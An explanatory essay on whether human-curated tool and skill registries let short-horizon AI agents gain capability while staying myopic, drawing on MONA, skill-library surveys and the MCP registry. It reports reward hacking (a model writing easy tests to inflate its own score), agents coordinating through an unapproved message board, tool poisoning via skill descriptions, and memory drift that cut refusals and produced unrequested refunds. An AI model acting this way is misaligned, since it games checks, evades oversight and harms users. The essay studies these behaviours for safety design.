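# Human-curated tool registries for short-horizon AI agents

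## Short-horizon agents and the tools they do not build

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called a *harness*, that lets it act, such as by searching the web, editing files, running programs, or filling in forms. The harness gives the model tools and files, carries out the actions that the model writes down, and returns the results. An agent's abilities therefore depend partly on its harness, tools and files, which people can improve without retraining the model.

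A *lasting tool* is code, instructions or a service that remains available after the task in which it was made or first used. One common form is the *skill*, a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads when a task requires it. Another is the *tool server*, a program that provides functions an agent can call, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside software. A *registry* is the store from which an agent may load lasting tools. It is *human-curated* if a person wrote or approved every addition and change.

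Some researchers have proposed making AI agents safer by having them pursue only near-term results. Such agents would have less reason to deceive people or follow long plans that nobody can check, but they would also have no reason to build tools whose benefits come later. If people write or approve the tools in a registry, capability might accumulate there while the agents stay short-sighted.

### What makes an agent myopic

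The technical word for short-sighted is *myopic*, and writers use it for three things that don't always occur together: a training objective that covers only the current task, decisions that ignore later consequences, and a deployment in which nothing persists between tasks.

The training objective has a standard form. In reinforcement learning a system acts, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, set out the ordinary objective, which in a simpler notation reads:

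$$\pi^{*} = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[ R_i + \gamma R_{i+1} + \gamma^2 R_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} R_T \big]$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for the action that the agent takes at the present step, $i$; $R_{i+1}$ is the reward at the next step, and so on up to $T$, the last step that counts. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ takes an average over the ways the steps may go, and argmax selects the policy with the largest total, written $\pi^{*}$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now; at $\gamma = 1$ it counts in full. At $\gamma = 0$ every later term vanishes and only the present reward remains:

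$$\pi^{*} = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

A *myopic agent* is one whose training or decisions give no weight to results after a short horizon, here the end of the current task. The task is the horizon that matters for tool-building. An agent with this horizon may plan for hours within a task and still give no weight to the next one. If the horizon were a single action, the agent would gain nothing by opening a file it would need one action later, unless somebody rewarded the opening itself.

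Most published training methods for agents fit that description. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent receives a single reward, at the end of the interaction. *SAPO* (2026) treats each episode as a finite problem tied to a single task. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) says the reward commonly stays at zero until a verifier, a program that checks the result, has judged the final state. Agents need not be short-sighted within an episode. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a discount factor of $\gamma = 1$ for text generation, on the grounds that a finite episode needs no discounting.

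The training horizon has already grown once. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the older practice of tuning a model on human preferences as a one-step problem, where the episode ended after a single response, and training for agents as running over many steps. All of these works describe research set-ups, and a company's production training may differ.

Some agents are short-sighted even within a task. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, a 2026 analysis of language-model agents, constructs "myopic traps", which are first moves that rank near the top on a step-by-step score but leave the answer much further away or out of reach. An agent that picks each action by how good it looks at that moment can therefore fail the task on its first move.

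An agent trained on a task-length objective may still consider what happens after the task. Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained only to predict the next token, a fragment of a word, nonetheless write coherent paragraphs. Developers also want models to give some weight to the distant future. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a user who asks for help with a bomb. The developer wants the model to refuse even if the bomb will not go off for a decade, although the training episodes may be short. *Open Problems with Myopia* likewise argues that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition.

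*Agents in the Large* (2026) describes agents that keep long-term memory, learn reusable procedures and carry experience from one task to another, but use all of it only to serve whichever task is active. On that account, persistent storage does not by itself lengthen an agent's horizon. The proposal for curated registries depends on this, because it combines a persistent store with an agent whose objective ends with the task.

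Today's agents are typically trained on an objective limited to the task at hand. Their decisions are short-sighted in some respects but not in others, and designers can choose whether anything persists in a deployment.

### Why some researchers want short horizons

One reason to use short-horizon agents is that they lack the motive to deceive for the sake of later reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* treats deception as giving up reward now for more reward later, and illustrates this with a button that brings +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that gives no weight to the next episode presses the button, while an agent that refrains is making a trade across time. The same kind of trade would lead a system to behave well under observation in order to gain something once the observation ends.

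A zero discount factor does not guarantee honesty, though. Suppose every agent that acts after time step 1,000 receives the −10, and an agent does not know which step it is at. If it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past step 1,000, its expected loss exceeds the +1, so it does best to refrain even if it counts only its own immediate reward. Agents that reason alike at different times raise a similar difficulty, because each may treat its own choice as evidence of what its predecessors chose. These are thought experiments about fairly sophisticated reasoners, and I would not give them as much weight as observed failures.

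The other reason concerns oversight. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. Such strategies can be hard for people to recognise. They give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder but which proved to be brilliant. In Go, the reward is exactly right because the goal is to win. Where the reward only approximates what people want, a strategy they don't understand may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the scoring, and overseers may be unable to tell which. Short horizons remove the incentive to learn such strategies, including the brilliant ones.

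It is less clear how much of this benefit remains when the agent's horizon is a whole task. Farquhar and colleagues mostly consider much shorter steps, and they concede that a very long or consequential single step is hard to evaluate. An agent with a task-length horizon still has an incentive to find opaque strategies within the task. But it lacks an incentive to prepare something in one task for use in another, and building a lasting tool is a natural way to do that.

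### The form-filling script

The cost of the short horizon shows up in ordinary work. Take an invented example. An agent fills in forms, one form per task. It could write a script that saves 4 minutes on every form, including the present one, but the script takes 40 minutes to write. On one form the balance is

$$4 - 40 = -36 \text{ minutes,}$$

so an agent judged on that form alone does not write the script. Over 200 forms the balance is

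$$200 \times 4 - 40 = 760 \text{ minutes,}$$

or more than twelve and a half hours saved. The script breaks even at the tenth form. The agent meets the same choice 200 times, and each time the answer is the same.

The agent may be perfectly able to write the script, and its refusal is correct by the measure that people have given it. A little foresight would not be enough to change its decision. If the agent gave each later form a fraction $\delta$ of the weight of the one before it, it would value the script at about $4/(1-\delta)$ minutes over a long run of forms, which exceeds 40 only when $\delta$ is above 0.9. With $\delta$ at 0.8, the agent would value the script at 20 minutes and still decline to write it.

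The result also depends on how people divide the work. If the agent receives 50 forms as one task, a script that takes 40 minutes to write saves 200 minutes, so even a strictly task-bound agent writes it. Underinvestment affects tools whose benefits are spread across separate tasks. An actual agent might also write the script when given only one form, since it learned from text in which programmers often automate repetitive work. The arithmetic describes what the agent's objective rewards, not necessarily what the agent will do.

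### Capabilities that become useful only later

Hassoon and Dredze (2026) present a formal result close to this example in *Capability-Gated Planning*. They ask what happens when a system that chooses scientific experiments can also take actions, such as building a microscope, that yield no information themselves but make better experiments possible.

The model problem has a hidden yes-or-no answer, and the planner must reach a set level of confidence at the lowest cost. It can always use a weak direct probe, which costs 1 and gives the right answer with probability $(1+\sigma)/2$, where $\sigma$ is the signal strength. It can also work through a chain of $d+1$ construction steps, each of which costs $c$ and gives no information. Completing the chain unlocks a precision probe, which costs 1 and always gives the right answer.

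In their definition, a policy that looks $d$ steps ahead scores each available action only by its cost and the joint distribution of the observations the planner could reach within $d$ steps of taking it. At equal cost, a more informative set of observations never scores lower. An action that is expected to yield some information about the question always outscores one that is expected to yield none. The policy takes the top-scoring action, observes the result and rescores the available actions. The score has no separate term for a capability that becomes useful after $d$ steps.

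When the planner considers the first construction step, the precision probe's answer is $d+2$ actions away, beyond its $d$-step horizon. Within that horizon, construction is equivalent to doing nothing at a loss of $c$. The planner therefore chooses the direct probe, which offers a little information. Afterward the chain is still unbuilt and the planner faces the same choice, so it probes again and never begins to build.

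From this Hassoon and Dredze prove that for every lookahead $d$ and every factor $K$, however large, there is a problem on which every policy of this kind incurs at least $K$ times the optimal cost. The optimal cost is at most $(d+1)c + 1$, while the cost of relying on direct probes grows in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$ as the signal weakens. With $d = 1$, $c = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, building and measuring has a cost of 7. By the paper's bound, reaching 95 per cent confidence by direct probes takes more than 2,000 probes on average. In a variant where a hidden factor confounds the direct probe, no number of probes suffices, and a policy that breaks ties against building never reaches the goal.

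A long enough planning horizon can solve any particular problem, but any fixed horizon fails when the chain of construction steps is too long. In the paper's simulations, a planner with horizon $H$, counting the final measurement, succeeded exactly when the chain had fewer than $H$ construction steps. In the main test, on simulated circuits with a two-step chain, a one-step planner built nothing and reached the goal in 0 of 100 worlds, while a planner that assigned an explicit value to missing capabilities succeeded in all 100. When the direct signal was strong, the difference disappeared, and the one-step planner did well without building anything.

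Random exploration was of limited help. A planner that chose at random a tenth of the time failed in all 30 runs where the direct route was nearly closed. When useless construction options were available, it chose those for most of its building.

Hassoon and Dredze constructed the problems to produce the failure, and they do not claim that real research is full of long capability chains. The theorem covers planners that score actions by near-term information. A language model need not choose its actions that way, and may choose to acquire a capability for reasons that such a score does not include.

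The form-filling agent also differs from their planner in having a near goal, so it needs a different remedy. Their planner has a distant goal but pursues it short-sightedly, so a better score fixes the problem. The form-filling agent's objective gives no weight to the other 199 forms, however well it plans. Rewarding it for the time that its script later saves would lengthen its horizon, which the safety argument requires to be short.

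### The proposal

The proposed solution is for people to build the tools that a myopic agent will not. Writing the script takes 40 minutes, which is worthwhile only over many forms. But if a person writes it and places it in the registry, the agent has good reason to load it for the next form, because doing so saves 4 minutes on that form. The writing, and any checking and upkeep, are left to someone who has reason to consider all 200 forms.

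There is little doubt that capability can grow outside a fixed model. Hassoon and Dredze cite several systems that do this, including Voyager, which keeps a library of skills for open-ended control, and FunSearch, which keeps a database of evolved programs. In each system, an unchanged generator does better as the store grows. These systems fill their stores by automated search. The proposal also uses a growing store, but people decide what goes into it.

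It also relies on an argument that Carlsmith makes in a more general form. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally within a year and do not know how. An AI system that works only for immediate reward could still help if you can recognise a good next step when you see one. The system proposes steps, you reward the ones you judge sound, and your judgement provides the long-term direction. Carlsmith grants that this may fail where people cannot tell good steps from bad ones, and that it may lose out to systems trained directly for long-term results.

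The argument means that people need not write every tool themselves, because they can assign an agent the task of writing one. An agent rewarded today for a working form-filling script will write it even if the agent gives no weight to later forms. A person can then decide whether to add the script to the registry.

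## What makes a registry human-curated

A registry is human-curated as long as only people have *write access* to it, the power to add, change or remove what later tasks will load, such as a form-filling script. Write access is a better test of human curation than authorship because an administrator can look up which accounts may alter the registry, but nobody can tell from a skill file whether a person wrote it or pasted it from a model's answer.

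The test applies only to the store that agents load from, not to drafts. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time, separates candidate skills from admitted ones and treats admission as the most important boundary in a skill's life. An agent can write any number of drafts without affecting later tasks, as long as it can't admit them itself.

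### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who writes | Who admits | Human-curated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write | A person | A person | Yes |
| The agent drafts and people approve | The agent | A person | Yes, but contested |
| The agent writes and automatic checks admit | The agent | A program or another model | No |
| The agent writes and keeps | The agent | The agent | No |

Under the first arrangement, a programmer writes the form-filling script. Under the second, the agent writes it as an assigned task, and the programmer reads it before adding it. Under the third, a test program adds the agent's script if the script fills ten sample forms correctly. Under the fourth, the agent saves the script directly, and the agent on the next task loads it.

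Much of the research that Li surveys uses automatic checks. The SkillOpt system accepts an edit to a skill only if results improve on tasks held back for testing. PSN makes edits provisionally and reverses them if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20 per cent. People wrote these rules, but they don't have to look at the skills that the rules allow. A test covers only what its author thought of, so a script that filled in forms correctly but also sent copies elsewhere could pass.

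Li concludes that curated skills outperform unverified ones that agents generate for themselves. However, the checks for admitting skills to those curated libraries are mostly automatic, so the libraries are curated in Li's sense but not human-curated.

It also matters who does the checking. *SoK*, a review of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), lists self-verification as the signal that Voyager learns from. If the agent does its own checking, the third arrangement amounts to the fourth.

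The second arrangement is contested because the agent writes the whole draft and the approver may not read all of it. Approving every draft is in effect the fourth arrangement with a delay, and relying on a program's checks is in effect the third. But people can still refuse a draft, and a rule against drafts written by models would be almost impossible to enforce. Such a rule would also give up the labour that agents save by writing the drafts.

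Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) describes how staff noticed that Claude, the company's model, kept writing the same script to apply Anthropic's styling to slides, so they asked it to save the script "as a tool for itself". The post does not mention anyone reading the script before Claude saved it, so people may have commissioned the tool without approving its contents. If someone did read it first, this was the second arrangement.

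### Memory and retraining

Agents can also carry things from one task to the next in memory or in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Jiang and colleagues define a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for stopping, and an interface for calling it. Memory of past episodes stores observations, which inform the agent's reasoning but are not procedures it can run.

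That distinction is clear in principle, but an agent could blur it by writing observations and instructions in the same notes. For example, "This form rejects spaces in the postcode" is an observation, and "run the space-removing script first" is an instruction. If later tasks load the notes, the instruction works as a lasting tool, whatever the designers call the file.

Retraining stores a change in weights, which people cannot read. Li includes systems that store skills as *adapters*, small sets of extra weights attached to a model. People can open and edit a skill made of text or code, but they can examine an adapter only by testing how the model behaves with it. An adapter also works only with a compatible model. Someone may approve a retrained model, but they have to rely on those tests.

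Some systems, such as MetaClaw, collect skills in a library and periodically train what they have accumulated into the model's weights. Deleting a skill from the library may then not remove what the model learned from it. Reviewers can read and withdraw each item in a registry separately only while the registry's contents stay outside the model.

### Inside a skill

The running example in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) is a skill for working with PDF files. Claude already had a good deal of knowledge about PDFs but limited ability to manipulate them, for instance to fill in a form. The skill is a folder containing a main file (SKILL.md), two other text files (reference.md and forms.md), and a Python script.

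SKILL.md opens with a short header containing the skill's name and description. At the start of a session, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. If the user then asks for help with a PDF form, Claude matches the request to the description and opens SKILL.md. That file refers to forms.md for form-filling, so Claude opens forms.md too but can leave reference.md closed. Claude can then run the script that extracts the PDF's form fields without reading the script or the PDF into its context, the text it works from. The same code gives the same result each time.

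Staged loading reduces the number of tokens a large registry adds to an agent's starting context. Anthropic estimates that a name and description take about 50 tokens, a full SKILL.md about 500, and reference files 2,000 or more. At those rates, an agent with 100 skills starts with about 5,000 tokens of names and descriptions. Also loading every SKILL.md and 2,000 tokens of reference material per skill would raise the total to about 255,000.

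The stages also affect what a reviewer must read. The agent sees the description, which may be a single sentence, in every task and uses it to decide whether to open the rest. Li cites work that manipulated which skills agents found and selected through the wording of descriptions alone, without running harmful code. If Claude opens a file only for one kind of request, a trial run may miss it. The agent can also run a script without reading it, so the reviewer may be the only one who reads it. Anthropic advises people who install a skill from a less trusted source to read all the bundled files, paying particular attention to images, scripts and any outside code the skill depends on.

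### Tool servers and the lists that name them

A tool server takes a longer route to an agent. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, a developer uploads a weather server to npm, a public store of software packages. The developer then submits a small metadata file to the official MCP Registry with the server's name, a description, the package's location, and how to start the server. Marketplaces copy new entries from the official registry, perhaps hourly, and harnesses are meant to read the marketplaces. Once someone installs the server, the agent can call its functions. A developer can instead publish the address of a remote server, which runs on a machine its operator controls.

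The official registry checks who is publishing. A developer proves control of a GitHub account or an internet domain and can then use only names that belong to that account or domain. Model Context Protocol gives the example of the user alice, who can publish io.github.alice/weather-server. For a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, the registry also checks for a label that matches the server's name, to stop anyone from claiming another developer's image. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how older versions of the registry accepted a claim without this check when the image store refused further requests.

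The official Model Context Protocol registry does not host server code and relies on package stores and marketplaces to scan it. Antanavicius, a maintainer quoted by the security company Socket, said the project was deferring both source-code scanning and countermeasures against *tool poisoning*, the planting of hostile instructions in a tool's description. The registry also does not test how a server behaves before listing it. Under the *Moderation Policy*, maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. The registry is therefore not human-curated, because anyone who controls a verified account may publish a server that was written by an agent and that no person has read.

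An organisation can add an *allowlist*, a list of the only servers or skills its agents may use. MCP Security Standard's *MCP-SUPPLY-02 — Trusted Package Sources and Registry Verification*, a template for such controls, includes a sample allowlist. One entry records a package's publisher, its minimum version, and a checksum for each listed version. A checksum is a short code computed from the package's contents that should change if the contents do. It can show that a package is the one somebody approved, but not whether approving it was a good decision. Another entry names only the publisher and its namespace, so the organisation must trust whatever that publisher releases next.

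Marketplaces and vendors' directories may add ratings, security checks or curation, and what "reviewed" means depends on who runs them. The marketplace ClawHub, for example, shows the results of automatic checks in its listing for *mcp-registry*, its skill for looking up MCP servers. A code scan found nothing, a risk analysis judged the skill apparently safe for searching, and a malware scan was still pending although the skill was already listed. A directory whose staff read and tried each tool before listing it would be human-curated, but one that listed whatever passed the scans would belong to the third arrangement, even if it also called its tools "reviewed".

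### A review process at Yahoo

Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, describes a more demanding process that he led at Yahoo, which has about 2,000 engineers. The company's agents kept giving generic advice that broke internal conventions. His team turned existing guides, security rules and procedures into 87 skills, 79 for the whole company and 8 for particular teams.

Each skill follows a template with seven parts: its purpose, the procedure, the tools to use, the words or error messages that should trigger it, the policies and sources behind it, the skills that should follow it, and automatic checks on the result. Bakal's sample skill for releasing a new version of a service sends 5 per cent of traffic to the new version and monitors errors and delays for ten minutes before moving the rest. For the most critical services, a person must approve the release. A skill can require this kind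 of approval for an action whether or not anybody has reviewed the skill itself.

A new skill starts from a source document, such as a written procedure. An authoring skill guides an agent through a first draft in minutes. An evaluation skill then has a model score the draft against 24 criteria and return structured feedback, and the author revises until the draft passes. The author submits it as a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared files, and the evaluation runs again. Every change must pass the review before it merges into the registry.

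Bakal names four of the review criteria: a correct procedure, complete source citations, automatic checks where they apply, and explicit connections to the skills that should follow. The review also requires any skill that creates a cloud resource to lead to another that applies the security settings, so reviewers have to consider what the agent will do next as well as the skill itself.

Engineers can report a skill that gives a wrong or incomplete result, and the team uses these reports in the next round of writing. In the first 57 days, the team merged 68 pull requests and dealt with all 26 reports.

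Yahoo's process is harder to classify because Bakal doesn't specify what a person does at the merge. He recommends review by "trusted committers", experienced maintainers who examine other people's contributions. Yahoo has the second arrangement if a maintainer reads each change and may refuse it, and the third if a maintainer merges whatever the evaluator passes, however many criteria it checks. The evaluator is also a skill in the same registry, so anyone who can change its instructions can change the standard for all later contributions.

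Carefully reviewing skills before adding them to the registry did not fully control what agents loaded. Engineers installed the skills once and then missed updates, so some agents could be following month-old versions. Other business units shipped their own collections, and in one case an agent picked a generic skill from another team's collection over the one that would have given the right answer. A claim that an agent uses a human-curated registry therefore has to hold for every collection the agent can load from.

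### Safeguards after approval

Li lists eight governance measures that a deployment would need. Three apply mainly before a skill enters:

- a scanner that combines checks of the code, a model's assessment, a trial in an isolated environment, and the history of the source;
- a manifest that declares the skill's dependencies, permissions, bundled models, network addresses and allowed tools;
- a release gate for policy and for specialist fields such as medicine.

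Two controls apply when an agent uses the skill. One is a check on whether the skill suits the request, and the other is containment, which limits the files, network connections and output channels the skill can reach. The remaining three cover the registry over time. The first is monitoring for descriptions that manipulate selection, and the second is a log of every addition, edit, merger, split and deletion. The third is a set of rules about ownership, removal and repair, including what happens when someone takes over an abandoned project.

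Li's eight measures do not include a person's approval of each change. A registry could adopt them all and still let agents write to it, and Li argues that systems which create and distribute skills automatically must also audit those operations automatically. The measures complement human curation, especially the log, which lets an outsider check who changed what. Version control already records the editor and date of each change. Li would also record the evidence that justified admitting a skill, so that a later reviewer can tell whether the reason still holds. Li based these recommendations on studies of separate attacks and partial defences, and found few systems that defend a skill throughout its life.

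### Hard cases

Suppose a model writes a 300-line skill and a person skims it for a minute before approving it. The registry is still human-curated, because the person could have refused. The definition doesn't require the approver to understand the skill, because no outsider could check that from the registry's permissions. The quality of approval is better treated as a separate matter, which malicious skills in public marketplaces have made pressing. A registry is no longer human-curated if a person sets the system to accept every draft, because that gives the model write access.

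An approved skill may also tell the agent to fetch its instructions from a web address. The reviewer has then approved only the address, and whoever controls the page can change what later tasks load. Such a skill takes the registry outside the definition unless people also approve each version of the page, or the harness rejects any page whose checksum differs from the approved one. Anthropic tells reviewers to look for instructions that connect the agent to untrusted outside sources. Fetching data, such as a weather forecast, is less of a problem in principle, but a model reads both data and instructions as text, and a forecast can contain hostile instructions.

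According to the Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody can change a version's metadata once it is public. However, the operator of a remote server can still replace the program running at the listed address.

A tool that stores notes for later tasks is harder to classify, because its code may stay unchanged after review. If the form-filling agent can save notes that later tasks load, it can change part of what persists between tasks. The registry is still human-curated, but the system around it is not, and the argument for curation concerns the whole system. Designers can erase the notes when each task ends, or hold them as drafts until a person approves them. They could also restrict the tool to fixed fields, such as the date a form last changed, which leaves little room to store a procedure. The issue already arises in practice. Li describes a system, MUSE-Autoskill,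 that gives each skill its own memory.

In the last case, people approve every skill, but the registry ranks the skills by how often agents use them. Agents' past choices then affect what later agents find, even though no text changes. Li counts reranking among ten operations that can change a library, and it matters more as the library grows. In one controlled test that Li reports, agents selected the right skill 92 per cent of the time from a library of 64 skills, and 64 per cent from a library of 256. Use is also a poor guide to quality, since some heavily used skills brought little gain in a benchmark in the survey.

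A registry that ranks skills by use is still human-curated as long as agents can find every approved skill. If a skill ranks so low that no agent ever sees it, the ranking has removed it in practice, and agents have gained some write access through their use of other skills. People can prevent this by setting the order themselves or by guaranteeing that a search can reach every approved skill.

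## Whether a curated registry leaves the agent short-sighted

People restrict write access to a registry so that the agent has no reason to prepare for later tasks. The argument that this works has four premises:

1. The agent's reward ends with the task.
2. Nothing the agent writes survives the task except through the registry.
3. Curators, the people who control the registry, admit tools by their own forecast of usefulness, and nobody rewards the agent for a tool's later results.
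4. The agent gains nothing by steering the curators.

If all four hold, the agent has no incentive to shape later tasks. The form-filling agent, for example, can affect tomorrow's forms only by getting something, such as a script, into the registry, and a person decides whether it goes in. Neither that decision nor tomorrow's results change the agent's reward for today's form.

An agent does not necessarily act on an incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance. They call it *hidden* if the learner would not come to adopt that behaviour more often than chance, however long it trained. The script would improve performance over 200 forms, so an incentive to write it is present. A reward that ends with each form is supposed to hide that incentive.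 Krueger and colleagues warn that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

### A reward that ends with the task

Myopic training does not guarantee myopic decisions. Suppose nothing an agent does in one training task affects any other. An agent whose goal is to finish the present form quickly will then behave the same way, and earn the same rewards, as one whose goal is to finish forms quickly in general, so training cannot favour either goal. The general goal may even be easier to learn, because it has no stopping point. The two agents behave differently only in deployment, when they can first do something during one form that helps with the next.

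Imitation could have the same effect. A language model learns from the writing of people who plan ahead, and it may plan ahead as they do. Farquhar and colleagues accept that if a developer gives a model a stable character, the model may pursue strategies that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

Training with a task-length reward does discourage an agent from preparing for later tasks, but mainly when the preparation takes enough time or effort to lower its score on the current one. If the form-filling agent spent 40 minutes on a script during training, its score on that form would fall, and it would become less likely to do so again. Adding one line to a notes file takes almost no effort, so training would hardly discourage it.

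An agent can also be strictly myopic and still behave in the way myopia was meant to prevent. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the extreme case of an agent whose only goal is not to press the button. It gives up the immediate reward, as a far-sighted agent would, but doesn't do so for a later gain.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether removing later rewards from the objective is enough to make an agent short-sighted. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. With a discount factor of zero, the next step should not count, so the agent should always defect. Agents trained with a standard method that adjusts the policy directly almost always defected.

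Q-learning, another standard method, estimates the reward that each action brings. It sometimes failed to produce a short-sighted agent. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although its objective gave later steps no weight. This happened because the agent tended to repeat its actions. Most cooperative moves followed other cooperative moves, which had already raised the reward, and most defections followed defections. Q-learning therefore credited the current action with the benefits of the earlier one.

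An agent with persistent notes could learn a similar habit. If it usually leaves helpful notes, it will usually find helpful notes in its later tasks, and training may reinforce the habit because it coincides with good results. Developers can prevent this by starting each training task with a fresh store whose contents don't depend on the agent's earlier actions. They can also test for the habit by giving the agent chances to do slightly worse on the present task in order to help a later one, and counting how often it takes them. This test gives better evidence about whether the agent is short-sighted than the reward function alone.

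### What survives outside the registry

Many agents can carry things from one task to the next in ways that no curator controls. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for unintended harmful changes in agents that change themselves through retraining, memory, new tools or new workflows.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked for three rounds on a collection of real software bugs and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then tested it on 160 requests for malicious code. Adding the strategies to its context, with the model's weights unchanged, reduced its refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent and raised the share of requests that produced harmful code from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

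In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models a record of past interactions and the feedback on each. They wrote 40 cases, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. In one example, refunds had gone together with high ratings, so a customer-service agent began to offer refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. On average, the models chose an action that fitted past success but harmed the user or the business in 71.8 per cent of cases with the record, and in none without it.

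The change could also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer interactions, the agent's behaviour was stable until round 60 and then became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

Neither experiment shows an agent preparing for a later task. The refund agent sought a good rating in the current conversation and used its memory to predict what would earn one. The result is indirectly relevant to the agent's horizon because memory carried the outcomes of earlier tasks into later ones, which made the agent's behaviour drift over a series of tasks that customers rated one at a time. An agent could use the same memory to prepare for later tasks if it ever acquired a reason to.

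The fall in refusals is harder to classify, and human approval might not have prevented it. The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing, so a person checking them for errors could easily have approved them. A curator who checks each item for faults may also miss an effect that comes from having many such items in context. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate only to 66.9 per cent.

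Shao and colleagues tested agents for ordinary carelessness with tools, using 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and prompted the agent to write a tool, for instance one that extracts an archive into a folder. The second was risky; in that example, the archive might contain a file whose path led outside the folder. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in the second task in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, with a range from 56 to 76 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the eight, also judged which cases were unsafe.

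Those failures divide almost evenly between vulnerable tools (34.5 per cent of cases) and sound tools that the agent used without a necessary check (31 per cent). A curator who reads tools before admitting them may catch the vulnerable ones, but approval does much less to stop an agent from later using a sound tool in the wrong place. In one of the study's examples, an agent wrote a tool to strip personal details from customer records and then reused it on medical records, where it left in the ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

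Shao and colleagues also planted malicious code in eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Across 371 samples, the six models' refusal rates ranged from 0.27 to 7.28 per cent. When the researchers told the agent to assess the project's safety first, refusals rose to about 69 per cent in the two models for which they report the change, so the agents had probably not been checking for safety unprompted. These results give a security reason for having somebody check the tools agents write, but they don't suggest that writing tools makes an agent far-sighted. The study dates from September 2025, and newer models may be more careful.

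Isolation can fail even where designers believe they have it. In a report for the evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had approved.

Designers cannot close one other channel, because the agent's ordinary work has to remain after the task ends. A coding agent leaves code with comments that the next agent reads, and a form-filling agent leaves completed forms. If later agents treat anything in those files as instructions, the work becomes a lasting tool that no curator has approved. In practice, the premise can only mean that later tasks load instructions from the registry alone and treat everything else as data. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so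 the premise holds only to a degree.

### Forecasts instead of results

Curators who commission a tool want the agent to do something that pays off later, and they must be able to reward it today without rewarding the later result. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, to do this. *Non-myopic approval* is a reward based on an overseer's forecast of an action's later usefulness. With $A_i$ for the approval at the present step, the objective is

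$$\pi^{*} = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R_i + A_i].$$

Writing the form-filling script takes 40 minutes and saves 4 on the current form. If a programmer foresees the remaining 199 forms and grants an approval worth more than 36 minutes, the agent does best to write the script. The agent is never rewarded for the hours the script later saves, and its reward does not change if the programmer's forecast is wrong.

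To show what this does to incentives, Farquhar and colleagues draw diagrams with arrows from each action, state and reward to whatever it affects. In these diagrams an agent has a *control incentive* over a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something for which it receives reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning there is such a path to every later reward:

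$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the action and $s_i$ is the state it directly affects. Without MONA, the agent has a control incentive over every later state. Under MONA, only the immediate reward $R_i$ and the approval $A_i$ count when the agent chooses $a_i$, and $a_i$ affects both only through $s_i$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has a control incentive over $s_i$, $R_i$ and $A_i$, but not over any later state or reward.

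If each task counts as one step, tomorrow's registry belongs to a later state, so the theorem supports the four-premise argument. However, the theorem is about the diagram, and it holds only if no arrow runs from later results back to the approval. It also doesn't limit what an agent may do within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in it.

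One of their experiments resembles an agent drafting tools for its own later use. A model first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a solution, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the solution passed.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. Its measured reward went up, but its solutions did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same rewards but did not use the solution's score to train the test-writing step. The agent's measured reward was lower, but its solutions were better. The agent came across the easy-test strategy under both kinds of training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

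The set-up was artificial. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to write as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Ten training runs for each method gave the same pattern. An agent that writes something in one step and uses it in the next can learn to write it for its own convenience, and it stops doing so when the earlier step is no longer trained on the later reward.

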